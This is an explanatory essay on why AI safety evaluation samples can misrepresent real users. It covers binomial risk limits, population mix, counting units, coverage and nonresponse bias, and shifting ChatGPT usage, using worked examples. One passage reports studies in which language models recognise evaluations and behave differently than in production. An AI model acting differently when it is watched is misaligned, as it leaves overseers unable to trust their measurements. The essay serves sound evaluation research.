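# When evaluation samples stop representing the people who actually use AI systems

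## What an evaluation sample stands for and what a risk guarantee claims

Developers and auditors estimate how often an AI system will misbehave by running it on a sample of prompts or conversations and grading the replies. They use the rate of bad replies to make a claim about future use, for instance that fewer than 4 in 1,000 conversations will go wrong. A test may cover a few thousand conversations, while a popular assistant handles millions. As in an opinion poll, the claim can be wrong if the people in the sample differ from the people it describes in ways that affect the result.

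The terms used here come from survey statistics. The target population is all the people, conversations or messages that the evaluators want to describe, in a stated product and period. The sampling frame is the list or log from which they can draw cases, and the sample is the set of cases they draw and grade. The frame is often narrower than the product's name suggests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's models from ChatGPT conversations. They used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and excluded enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. They note that their rates best describe that part of ChatGPT use.

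The failure rate is the share of conversations or replies in which the system does the unwanted thing that the evaluators are measuring. The rate can change depending on whether they count conversations or replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card (the document published with a model) of Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual replies, but an outsider cannot work out the rate per reply because the card doesn't include the number of harmful replies.

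A failure rate also applies to a particular population, even if no one names it. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that a metric and the data behind it together estimate a model's performance for one specific population. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for each controlled trial of an AI system to state the people, tasks, organisational setting and system version for which its findings should hold. It makes sense to report failure rates the same way, since "0.2% of conversations" means little unless the reader knows whose conversations they are.

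### From a count to a guarantee

A hypothetical assistant serves three kinds of use. It fails in 0.1% of conversations in general work, 0.2% of those with students, and 2% of those with people seeking health or emotional support. The evaluators do not know these rates. They draw 10,000 conversations from the log they have, of which 7,000 are general work, 2,500 come from students and 500 come from people seeking support. They find 7, 5 and 10 failures respectively, for a total of 22 and an overall failure rate of 0.22%.

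A second draw of 10,000 from the same log might well turn up 16 failures, or 29, so evaluators shouldn't promise a rate of exactly 0.22%. They instead state an upper limit, which they find by asking how high the true rate could be before a count as low as 22 became hard to believe. At a true rate of 0.25%, a test of this size would produce 22 failures or fewer about 32% of the time, so 0.25% is still plausible. At 0.40%, a count that low would occur about once in 700 tests. The chance is 5% at a true rate of roughly 0.31%, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit.

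In symbols, with $n$ tests, $k$ failures and an accepted chance of error $\delta$ (here 0.05), the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j} = \delta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate is $p$. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper-Pearson limit. They also call it the exact binomial limit because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. A risk guarantee needs only this upper limit. The method also gives a lower limit, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is often zero for rare failures.

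When a test finds no failures, the equation becomes $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and its solution is close to $3/n$, which is known as the "rule of three". A clean result therefore sets a definite upper limit on the failure rate, though often a higher one than the result suggests. In Kaur's calculation, no failures in 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would get through a test of that size with no failures 59% of the time.

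A risk guarantee is a statement of the form "the failure rate in use is at most 0.31%, with 95% confidence". Readers of safety reports easily confuse the two numbers. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same limit to control policies learned by trial and error, distinguishes them. Confidence describes the uncertainty that comes from testing a finite number of cases. A team that follows the procedure repeatedly will get a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. How much failure is acceptable is a separate decision about risk. If a company has decided to release its assistant only at a failure rate of 0.4% or below, a limit of 0.31% meets that threshold. Raising the confidence to 99% would make the threshold harder to meet, but the threshold would still be 0.4%.

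### What the guarantee takes for granted

One easily broken assumption of the binomial formula is that the evaluators fixed the number of tests in advance. If a developer recomputes the limit after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good enough, the result is more likely to look too favorable by chance, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that stays valid whenever the developer stops. That limit bounds the probability that the next case shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, rather than an ordinary failure rate, but repeated checking causes the same problem for both.

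The formula also treats the cases as independent. Test prompts often are not, because their writers produce them from a few templates, and a system that fails on one paraphrase tends to fail on others from the same template. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, a correlation of only 0.1 within groups of ten prompts nearly doubles the variance, so 10,000 such prompts give about as much precision as 5,300 independent ones.

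A careful evaluator can fix both of these problems within the test, but the remaining assumption concerns the world outside it. The formula bounds the failure rate of the process that produced the tested cases, so it applies to future users only if the same process produces their conversations. The weakest form of this condition that statisticians commonly use is exchangeability. Tested and future conversations are exchangeable if shuffling them together would leave their joint distribution unchanged, so that nothing about a conversation hints at which group it came from. Li, Hays and colleagues start from a stronger assumption, that every test input is drawn independently from the fixed distribution the system will meet after release. They then extend their method to tests that draw tasks from a different distribution, acknowledging that real test pipelines seldom satisfy their starting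 assumption.

Without some assumption that links the test cases to the cases in use, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. To show this, Kaur describes a system that fails only on a certain kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test will come back clean while the system fails nearly everyone. More data from the same test does not supply the link, and a log of past traffic does not supply it automatically. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will generate the next ones. Someone has to argue for the link from knowledge of the product and its users.

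*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a publication from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The margins of error are larger for the wider universe because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider universe. This distinction allows more honest reporting of sampling error, but it doesn't establish whether the people who use the system ask similar questions.

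### A correct calculation and a false guarantee

In the example, general work makes up 70% of the tested conversations but only 50% of actual use, while requests for health or emotional support make up 5% of the tested conversations and 20% of actual use.

| Kind of use | Failure rate | Conversations tested | Failures found | Share of test | Share of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General work | 0.1% | 7,000 | 7 | 70% | 50% |
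| Students | 0.2% | 2,500 | 5 | 25% | 30% |
| Health or emotional support | 2% | 500 | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| All | | 10,000 | 22 (0.22%) | 100% | 100% |

The failure rate in actual use is the average of the three rates, with each one counted according to its share of use:

$$0.5 \times 0.1\% + 0.3 \times 0.2\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 0.51\%.$$

The evaluators guaranteed a failure rate of at most 0.31%, but the rate in actual use is about 0.51%. A company with a 0.4% limit would therefore have released an assistant that exceeds it. The evaluators counted correctly and used the exact formula, and the system failed in each group as often as it does in real life. Bad luck cannot explain the gap, because a random sample of 10,000 conversations from actual use would contain about 51 failures on average, and would contain 22 or fewer only about four times in a million. The 5% chance of error that the evaluators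 accepted covers only this kind of luck.

The 0.22% failure rate is correct for a different population, one with a 70/25/5 mix. The gap between 0.22% and 0.51% can be divided by group. Too much general work in the test accounts for −0.02 percentage points, slightly too few students for +0.01, and too few people seeking support for +0.30. Almost all of the error comes from the one group in which the system fails often. If the assistant had failed at the same rate with everyone, the wrong mix would not have affected the estimate. A mismatch in the sample's makeup matters to the extent that it coincides with differences in failure rate, so an evaluator cannot judge a sample by its demographics alone.

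A guarantee can also overstate the risk. If the test had used the 50/30/20 mix and actual use had been 70/25/5, the evaluators would have expected 51 failures and a limit of about 0.64%, while the true rate would have been 0.22%. The guarantee would be true, but its limit would be nearly three times the actual rate, which might hold back a system that deserved release.

### Users, behaviour and grading

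In the example, test and use differed only in who was asking and therefore what they asked. The failure rate for each kind of case was the same. This is covariate shift, the form of mismatch that survey researchers know best. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) connects AI evaluations to survey research in this way and treats covariate shift together with selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people who supply data differ from those who do not.

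The system's behaviour on the same kind of case can also change. A developer may update the model after the test, rewrite its standing instructions, or connect it to a search tool that the test environment lacked. The 2% in the table might then become 1% or 4%, and nobody could detect this from the mix of users alone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* likewise separates a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Changes to the system can matter more than any shift in the users. When Williams and colleagues replayed logged conversations through a new model to forecast its failure rates, their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live product.

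Grading can differ too. Kaur observes that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline replies, produces a higher failure rate from the same system. If the grader in the running example overlooked half of the failures, the count would drop to 11 and the upper limit to about 0.18%, with no change in the assistant or its users. Human graders also bring in sampling problems. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* gives the example of raters whose command of English affects both whether they drop out of a study and what ratings they give, which skews the remaining panel.

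Distinguishing these problems matters because they have different remedies. Giving some cases more weight than others to correct the mix of users in a sample can address covariate shift, but it does not correct for a changed system prompt or a lenient grader. An evaluator whose forecast turns out wrong should therefore not assume that a change in users caused the error.

Even a sample that perfectly represents the users will yield the wrong rate if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. It is hard to predict whether the measured rate will be too high or too low. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety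 and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models that had to respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose pushed the results in opposite directions.

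### Representative samples and stress tests

Evaluators often describe a sample as representative, but the word has several meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) discusses six that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller compiled in 1979, one of which is merely an unsupported assertion. Two of the others matter most here. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its actual proportion, or it can be like Noah's Ark, including some of every group without regard to proportions.

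The miniature is the better sample for estimating a plain failure rate. An ark with equal numbers from the three groups in the running example would show a rate of about 0.77%, which doesn't match any population of interest. But it would contain some 3,300 conversations with people seeking support instead of 500, so it would measure that group's failure rate much more precisely. An evaluator who knows each group's true share of the population can make good use of the ark, provided the report leaves out the unadjusted average.

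The designers of a stress test deliberately depart from the miniature and choose prompts because they are hard: attacks, invented dilemmas, or real requests on which an earlier model misbehaved. Much published safety testing uses such prompts, which look little like everyday traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to check this against.

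Williams and colleagues ran a rare direct test of what each kind of sample can predict. They asked whether various sorts of disallowed content would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model, and looked at the 13 cases in which the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from a uniform sample of ordinary traffic got the direction right in 12. Forecasts from "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, got it right in 7, about what chance would produce. Thirteen cases are few, but the challenging prompts did poorly even though they also came from real users. One plausible reason is that prompts chosen because an old model failed on them show whether the developer has fixed those failures, while a new model may fail somewhere else.

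Stress tests are still necessary. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a representative sample of a million, and a rate of once in 10 million may be too high for the gravest harms. Hard prompts are the practical way to look for such failures. They can also settle whether the system is capable of a behaviour when sampling cannot, because a single reproduced failure is proof, and no number of clean runs can rule the behaviour out. But a stress test does not measure how often the system fails in use. A system that often fails on hard prompts may very rarely fail among users. And if the assistant in the example withstood 10,000 attempts to trick it into giving out weapon designs, it would still give a bad answer 2% of the time to people who write to it in plain words about their health.

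## Deciding whose use the evaluation should describe

The evaluators in the example tested a different mix of conversations from the one their promise covered. They might have noticed the difference if they had first written down whose use the failure rate should describe. That choice comes before any sampling and can determine the result by itself. Suppose general work and student use keep their five-to-three ratio, so that the assistant fails in about 0.14% of those conversations overall. It then stays within the company's 0.4% limit only if people seeking health or emotional support start no more than 14% of all conversations. At 20%, their share of actual use, the failure rate is 0.51%, and at 25% it would be 0.60%.

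### Which people, which product and which weeks

Current users are the natural target for a company monitoring a product already on the market, because its logs record what they ask. A release decision concerns the people who will use the system afterwards, and if the product is growing fast, most of them may be new. *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*, published by ICT Business, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Anthropic's Claude app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, 640% more than a year earlier. By that estimate, at least 86% of them were not monthly users of the app a year before.

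New features also bring new requests. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media has risen to 7.8% since the company released a new image generator in April 2026. A claim about future use therefore depends on a forecast of the mix of requests, and it would be safer for an evaluator to give the failure rate for several plausible mixes than for one.

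A regulator might want the evaluation to describe all adults, to learn what would happen if everyone used the system. But people who never use it produce no conversations, and weighting existing users to match the adult population doesn't show what non-users would ask.

Some of the people at risk from an AI system never use it. Clinicians type the queries into a tool that searches health records, but a wrong summary harms the patient. An applicant may never see the software that ranks applications. In such cases the evaluator should count failures per patient or per applicant, because a rate per user doesn't describe the people at risk.

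The choice of product matters as much as the choice of people, because requests differ between chatbots. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbots, shows that 63.3% of requests to Perplexity sought information, against 34.2% for ChatGPT, while Claude had the largest share of requests for technical help, at 17.0%. Requests can also differ between plans of the same product. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the cheap Go plan, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

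The mix of uses also changes over the year. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Questions about schoolwork climbed in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving and fell by half over the winter break. If the student share in the running example halved from 30% to 15% and the other two kinds of use grew in proportion, the failure rate would rise from 0.51% to 0.58% with no change in the assistant. The mix varies by time of day as well. Health questions peaked at about one conversation in eight at around 5 and 6 am, so a log drawn from office hours would contain too few of them.

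### People, conversations and messages

After choosing the population, the evaluator has to choose what to count. Suppose that in one week 20,000 people start 100,000 conversations with the assistant, in the 50/30/20 mix. Most of those seeking support use it lightly, but 500 come back several times a day and write at length.

| People | Number | Conversations each | Replies per conversation | Total replies | Conversations with a failure |
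|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General work | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Students | 7,500 | 4 | 4 | 120,000 | 60 |
| Support, light users | 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 40,000 | 80 |
| Support, heavy users | 500 | 32 | 30 | 480,000 | 320 |
| All | 20,000 | | | 840,000 | 510 |

The heavy users are 2.5% of the people and send 57% of the messages. The same week now gives four different failure rates:

- Per conversation, the rate is 510 in 100,000, or 0.51%.
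- Per reply, it is 510 in 840,000, or about 0.06%, if each failed conversation contains one bad reply.
- If every person counts equally, whatever their number of conversations, the average rate is 0.38%.
- About 2.1% of people meet at least one failure during the week, if each conversation fails independently of the others.

The assistant would fall under the company's 0.4% limit only if the evaluation weighted people equally rather than conversations. All of these figures are correct, but a limit stated per conversation should be compared with a rate per conversation. For a harm that builds up in one person, such as a delusion the assistant reinforces, the share of people who encounter a failure is more informative. Nearly half of the heavy users would encounter one within the week.

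Real use can be even more lopsided than this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studied 195,271 conversations in which people had a chatbot write fiction. Of roughly 10,000 users, 2% produced more than 80% of these conversations. Fiction made up 34% of the whole collection, but only 7.1% when counting one conversation per user. The pattern is milder in work tools. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), the most intensive 20% of users carried out 59% of the tasks, and 12% of these heavy users were active on only one day.

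For rare and sensitive subjects, counting people rather than messages or conversations can make the problem look several times larger. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did, as heise online reported in *ChatGPT*. In the Rutgers panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, yet 49% of people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. The results also depend on how the subject is defined. When the researchers used a classifier that looked for health in every conversation and included emotional support, the share of conversations rose to 22%.

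Demographic balance also depends on whether the evaluation counts users or messages. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) describes a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which men and women were equally likely to say they used chatbots but men used them more often. A test with equal numbers of men and women would match the users in that survey but underrepresent men's messages.

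### How quickly the users have changed

The newest broad figures come from OpenAI, which runs an automated classifier on a million messages a month from adults on individual ChatGPT plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined the files OpenAI released in October 2026.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
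| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Work's share of ChatGPT use fell by about nine percentage points a year, so a test set that matched ChatGPT's traffic in 2024 would now contain far too many work tasks. Some of the decline may come from people switching products. The figures leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). For an evaluator whose target population includes both products, the figures therefore don't show that coding has become rare.

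The change began well before 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, found that non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use. Among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Users aged 18 to 25 still sent nearly half of all messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

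The two sets of figures cannot be combined into one series. The 2025 study put non-work use above 70% by June 2025, while the newer series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. OpenAI had enlarged its monthly sample and restated the earlier months, so the lower figure does not show that people had gone back to using ChatGPT for work. The restated series also starts lower, at 48.4% in July 2024. Evaluators who take a population's makeup from published figures should therefore use only one version of them.

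Language is easy to overlook. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mostly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). An English-only test can provide little evidence of how the system treats them.

It also matters whether use changes because existing users change their habits or because new people arrive. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found clear trends in the population as a whole but much weaker ones within individuals, which suggests that much of the change comes from a shift in who uses the system. OpenAI's figures point partly the other way, since ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though they may have been making the same kinds of requests. A developer who keeps testing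 with the same panel of long-standing users could easily miss changes that newcomers bring.

### The LENS study of shifting prompts

Changes in who uses a system and how they use it matter to an evaluator only if they affect how well the system works. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tried to measure both the changes and their effect on performance, using a method they call LENS. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million prompts from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They kept only the opening prompts in English from April 2023 to May 2024 and split them by period, user group and place. They grouped users by how early they had arrived and how many prompts they sent per day, using internet addresses as a proxy for individuals.

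Each of 192 pairings matched two parts of the data, say California and Tokyo. One copy of a small language model was trained on prompts and answers from California, and a second copy on data from Tokyo. Both copies then answered prompts from Tokyo, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which answer was better. The "loss rate" is the share of these contests that the copy with mismatched training data lost.

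They measured the shift itself by comparing 1,000 prompts from each side on four metrics. The most sensitive was MAUVE, which converts texts into numerical summaries of their meaning, sorts these into clusters and compares how often each side's texts fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the two sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random splits of WildChat scored 0.96.

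| What differed | MAUVE | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract reports large performance drops with a "73% average loss", which is the average of the three loss rates. This does not mean that quality fell by 73%, since a model can lose most contests by a small margin. For prompts from different periods, the contest was fairly close.

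The shift between periods and the loss rate both grew as the gap between training and test data lengthened, but this is only a correlation, and other things also changed over time. WildChat's answers came from various OpenAI models, so a copy trained on later data may have learned from better answers as well as newer prompts. The link does not hold across the three kinds of split, since user groups had the smallest measured shift but nearly twice the loss rate of periods. The comparisons were also unequal, because both copies could learn from the same early months in the comparison over time but learned from separate groups or places in the other two. Heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so a copy trained on their group may have seen near-duplicates of the test prompts.

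A larger gap between the study and an evaluator's problem is that Seegmiller and Preum varied the training data, while an evaluator wants to know how inaccurate a failure rate measured on one population is for another. They didn't test the mismatched copy on its own population, so the results don't show how much worse it became when the users changed. WildChat also doesn't represent typical use, according to Hicke and Tomlinson, who found that it leans heavily towards proficient "power" users.

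The better-supported finding is that prompts from different times, groups and places differ far more than random splits do, which is direct evidence against assuming exchangeability. As a quick check, an evaluator could use a measure like MAUVE to compare the test set with each month's traffic. A low score would be a reason to investigate. However, the failure rate could change while the score stays high, since a small group in which the system often fails barely affects the measure.

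### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the provider intends the system to be used, including job applicants who do not use it themselves. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as the purpose requires. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

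The Act gives no number for "sufficiently", and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found no generally accepted definition of a representative sample. The Act's standard also depends on the system's intended purpose, while a risk guarantee concerns actual use. A provider that built an assistant for office work could reasonably argue that testing it on office workers satisfies Article 10, even if a fifth of its conversations turned out to be about health. A general assistant like the one in the example is not high-risk merely because people ask it health questions, so its developer may have no duty under Article 10.

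### A written target population for the example

The notes accompanying OpenAI's usage figures are a fair model for a written definition because they state the unit (a message), the product, the months, the minimum age and the main exclusions. The company in the running example must decide on a release, and its limit is a rate per conversation, so its evaluation should describe conversations after release. Its specification could read as follows.

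> The failure rate describes all conversations that people with a declared age of 18 or over start on the assistant's individual plans, free or paid, in the first 12 weeks after release, from 1 February to 25 April 2027. It covers every country and language in which we offer the assistant, and it includes people who do not let us use their data, although our log omits them. It excludes business accounts and other companies' software, and it does not describe harm to people who are not users. Each conversation counts once, in the week of its first message, however long it continues. We expect 50% of conversations to be general work, 30% to come from students and 20% to involve health or emotional support. A conversation that touches on health or emotional support at any point counts in that last group, even if a student starts it. We will compare this mix with actual traffic every week and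 recalculate the rate if the share of health or emotional support falls below 15% or rises above 25%. We will also report the share of people who experience at least one failure in a week.

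## Finding who is missing from the data

The company's specification includes people who do not let it use their data, but its log has none of their conversations, so the evaluators cannot read their requests or grade the replies. The evaluators can still calculate how much the missing conversations could change the failure rate, and they can often use usage totals to learn something about who is missing.

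Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to list the ways a survey's result can depart from the truth. One is measurement error, in which a survey records the wrong value for someone it has reached, for instance because a question was badly worded. In AI evaluation, much of this error comes from grading. On 141 safety items from the AILuminate benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) traced 43.8% of the variance to differences between three judges and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt.

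The other part is representation error, in which the people who supply data differ from the target population. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, divide it into four types. Sampling error is chance variation in who is drawn, which the binomial limit accounts for, and adjustment error comes from badly chosen weights. The other two, coverage error and nonresponse bias, are selection errors. Coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample, because the frame lacks part of the population. Nonresponse bias arises later, when some people in the frame supply data and others do not. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, find both selection errors in the human data that developers use to align AI systems, and note that neither shrinks as the sample grows.

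Sen and colleagues point out that an online platform acts as its own sampling frame. Users who have turned off data sharing are missing from the log, which is a coverage problem. If evaluators rely on ratings, users who are in the log but never rate a conversation create a nonresponse problem. Nonresponse is easier to fix because evaluators can grade the unrated conversations themselves, but they can't use the log to recover conversations it never recorded.

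### How much a gap in the log can cost

Let $u$ be the share of the target population that is missing from the frame, $\bar{Y}_C$ the failure rate among the covered cases and $\bar{Y}_U$ the rate among the uncovered ones. The true rate is $\bar{Y} = (1-u)\bar{Y}_C + u\bar{Y}_U$, so the bias of a perfect measurement of the covered cases is

$$\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y} = u\,(\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_U).$$

In the running example, the assistant has so far failed in 2% of all conversations with people seeking health or emotional support. Suppose instead that half of these conversations, or 10% of all use, are missing from the log because the users turned off data sharing. Suppose also that the assistant fails in 4% of the missing ones, perhaps because people who guard their privacy bring harder problems.

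| Kind of use | Share of all use | In the log? | Failure rate | Contribution to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General work | 50% | Yes | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Students | 30% | Yes | 0.2% | 0.06 points |
| Support, sharing data | 10% | Yes | 2% | 0.20 points |
| Support, not sharing data | 10% | No | 4% | 0.40 points |
| All | 100% | | | 0.71% |

The logged 90% of use contributes 0.31 percentage points to the true failure rate of 0.71%, so the failure rate in the log is 0.31/0.9, or 0.34%. The formula gives the same gap, since 0.1 × (0.34 − 4) is about −0.37 percentage points. The missing conversations are a tenth of all use and contain 56% of the failures. A test of 100,000 logged conversations would typically put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.38%, so the company would release the assistant under its 0.4% rule.

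Because the bias is a product, the size of the gap alone is a poor guide to it. If one in five of the missing conversations went wrong, a gap of only 2% would cause slightly more bias than the one in the table.

The best-known failure in polling shows how easily people confuse coverage error with nonresponse. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, polled 10 million people, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide. The magazine had taken names from its own readers, telephone lists and club membership lists, which left out many poorer voters. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, call the poll the canonical example of coverage error, yet they cite research that attributes most of the error to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. If that research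 is right, a complete list of voters would probably not have corrected the forecast. Similarly, a log that contained every user would not make the ratio of thumbs-down clicks accurate, because the users who click may differ from those who don't.

### Why a low response rate need not mean a large bias

For nonresponse, each case $i$ in the frame has some chance $\rho_i$ of supplying data, called its response propensity. The bias of the rate among those who respond is approximately

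$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho, y)}{\bar{\rho}},$$

where $y$ is 1 for a failed conversation and 0 for a good one, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the mean propensity, in effect the response rate. The covariance is positive if failed conversations are more likely than good ones to draw a response. When it is zero there is no bias, however few people respond, a condition that *Against All Odds* credits to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem. The coverage formula is the special case in which every propensity is either 0 or 1.

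In the example, a week's log holds 90,000 conversations, of which 310 failed. The evaluators look only at those that users rated, and we can grant them perfect grading. The result depends on who rates:

| Good conversations rated | Failed conversations rated | Overall response rate | Failure rate among rated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.34% |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 1.70% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.09% |
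| 70% | 35% | 70% | 0.17% |

With a 2% response rate, the estimated failure rate can be correct, five times too high or four times too low. Even with a 70% response rate, the estimate is about half the true rate if people are half as likely to rate a failed conversation as a successful one.

*Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017) describes a 2008 study in which the survey researchers Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva examined 959 estimates from 59 surveys with varying response rates. They used variables for which the bias could be calculated, and found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias of its estimates. This is unsurprising given the formula, because a survey has one response rate but a separate covariance for each question, so some of its answers can be badly biased and others hardly at all. The US National Academies conclude that raising the response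 rate does not reliably fix bias.

Later work has qualified the finding without overturning it. J. Michael Brick and Roger Tourangeau combined the biases within each of the 59 surveys into a single score and found that the scores correlated with response rates, though how strongly depended on how they built the score. They concluded that response rates are poor predictors of bias "but they are far from irrelevant". *Against All Odds* also cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers in which lower response rates were associated with more bias. A high response rate limits bias because it leaves fewer nonrespondents who could differ from the people who responded. Feedback on AI systems rarely has that protection, since typically no more than a few percent of conversations receive any.

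### What the logs leave out

Williams and colleagues had access to about 1.3 million real conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, which is better access than almost any outside evaluator could expect. They also published a full list of what they left out of their ChatGPT experiments. The right-hand column below gives plausible consequences of these exclusions, which the study did not measure.

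| Left out | What a failure rate from the remaining traffic might miss |
|---|---|
| Users who do not allow their data to be used for model improvement | Private or sensitive requests |
| Temporary Chats | Questions that people don't want in their history |
| Conversations with attached files | Medical results, contracts, photographs |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work with an employer's confidential material |
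| API traffic | Other companies' products built on the model |
| Codex, the coding agent | Actions on files and live systems |
| OpenAI employees | Probably little, unless staff use the product unusually heavily |
| Models other than the GPT-5-series Thinking models | Failures typical of quicker replies |

An exclusion causes coverage error only if the target population includes what it removes. The specification in the running example rules out business accounts and other companies' software, so the exclusions in the Enterprise and API rows would not cause coverage error, but excluding temporary chats and attachments would. Williams and colleagues dropped attachments because of technical limits in their processing pipeline rather than for privacy, but the effect on the sample is the same. For example, the log misses a health user who uploads a blood test and asks what it means.

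Who shares data depends largely on default settings. According to OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on*, sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, though users can switch it off. It is off by default for Business, Enterprise, Edu and API customers. Data collected for training therefore usually excludes a student who uses ChatGPT through a university account but includes a classmate with a personal account.

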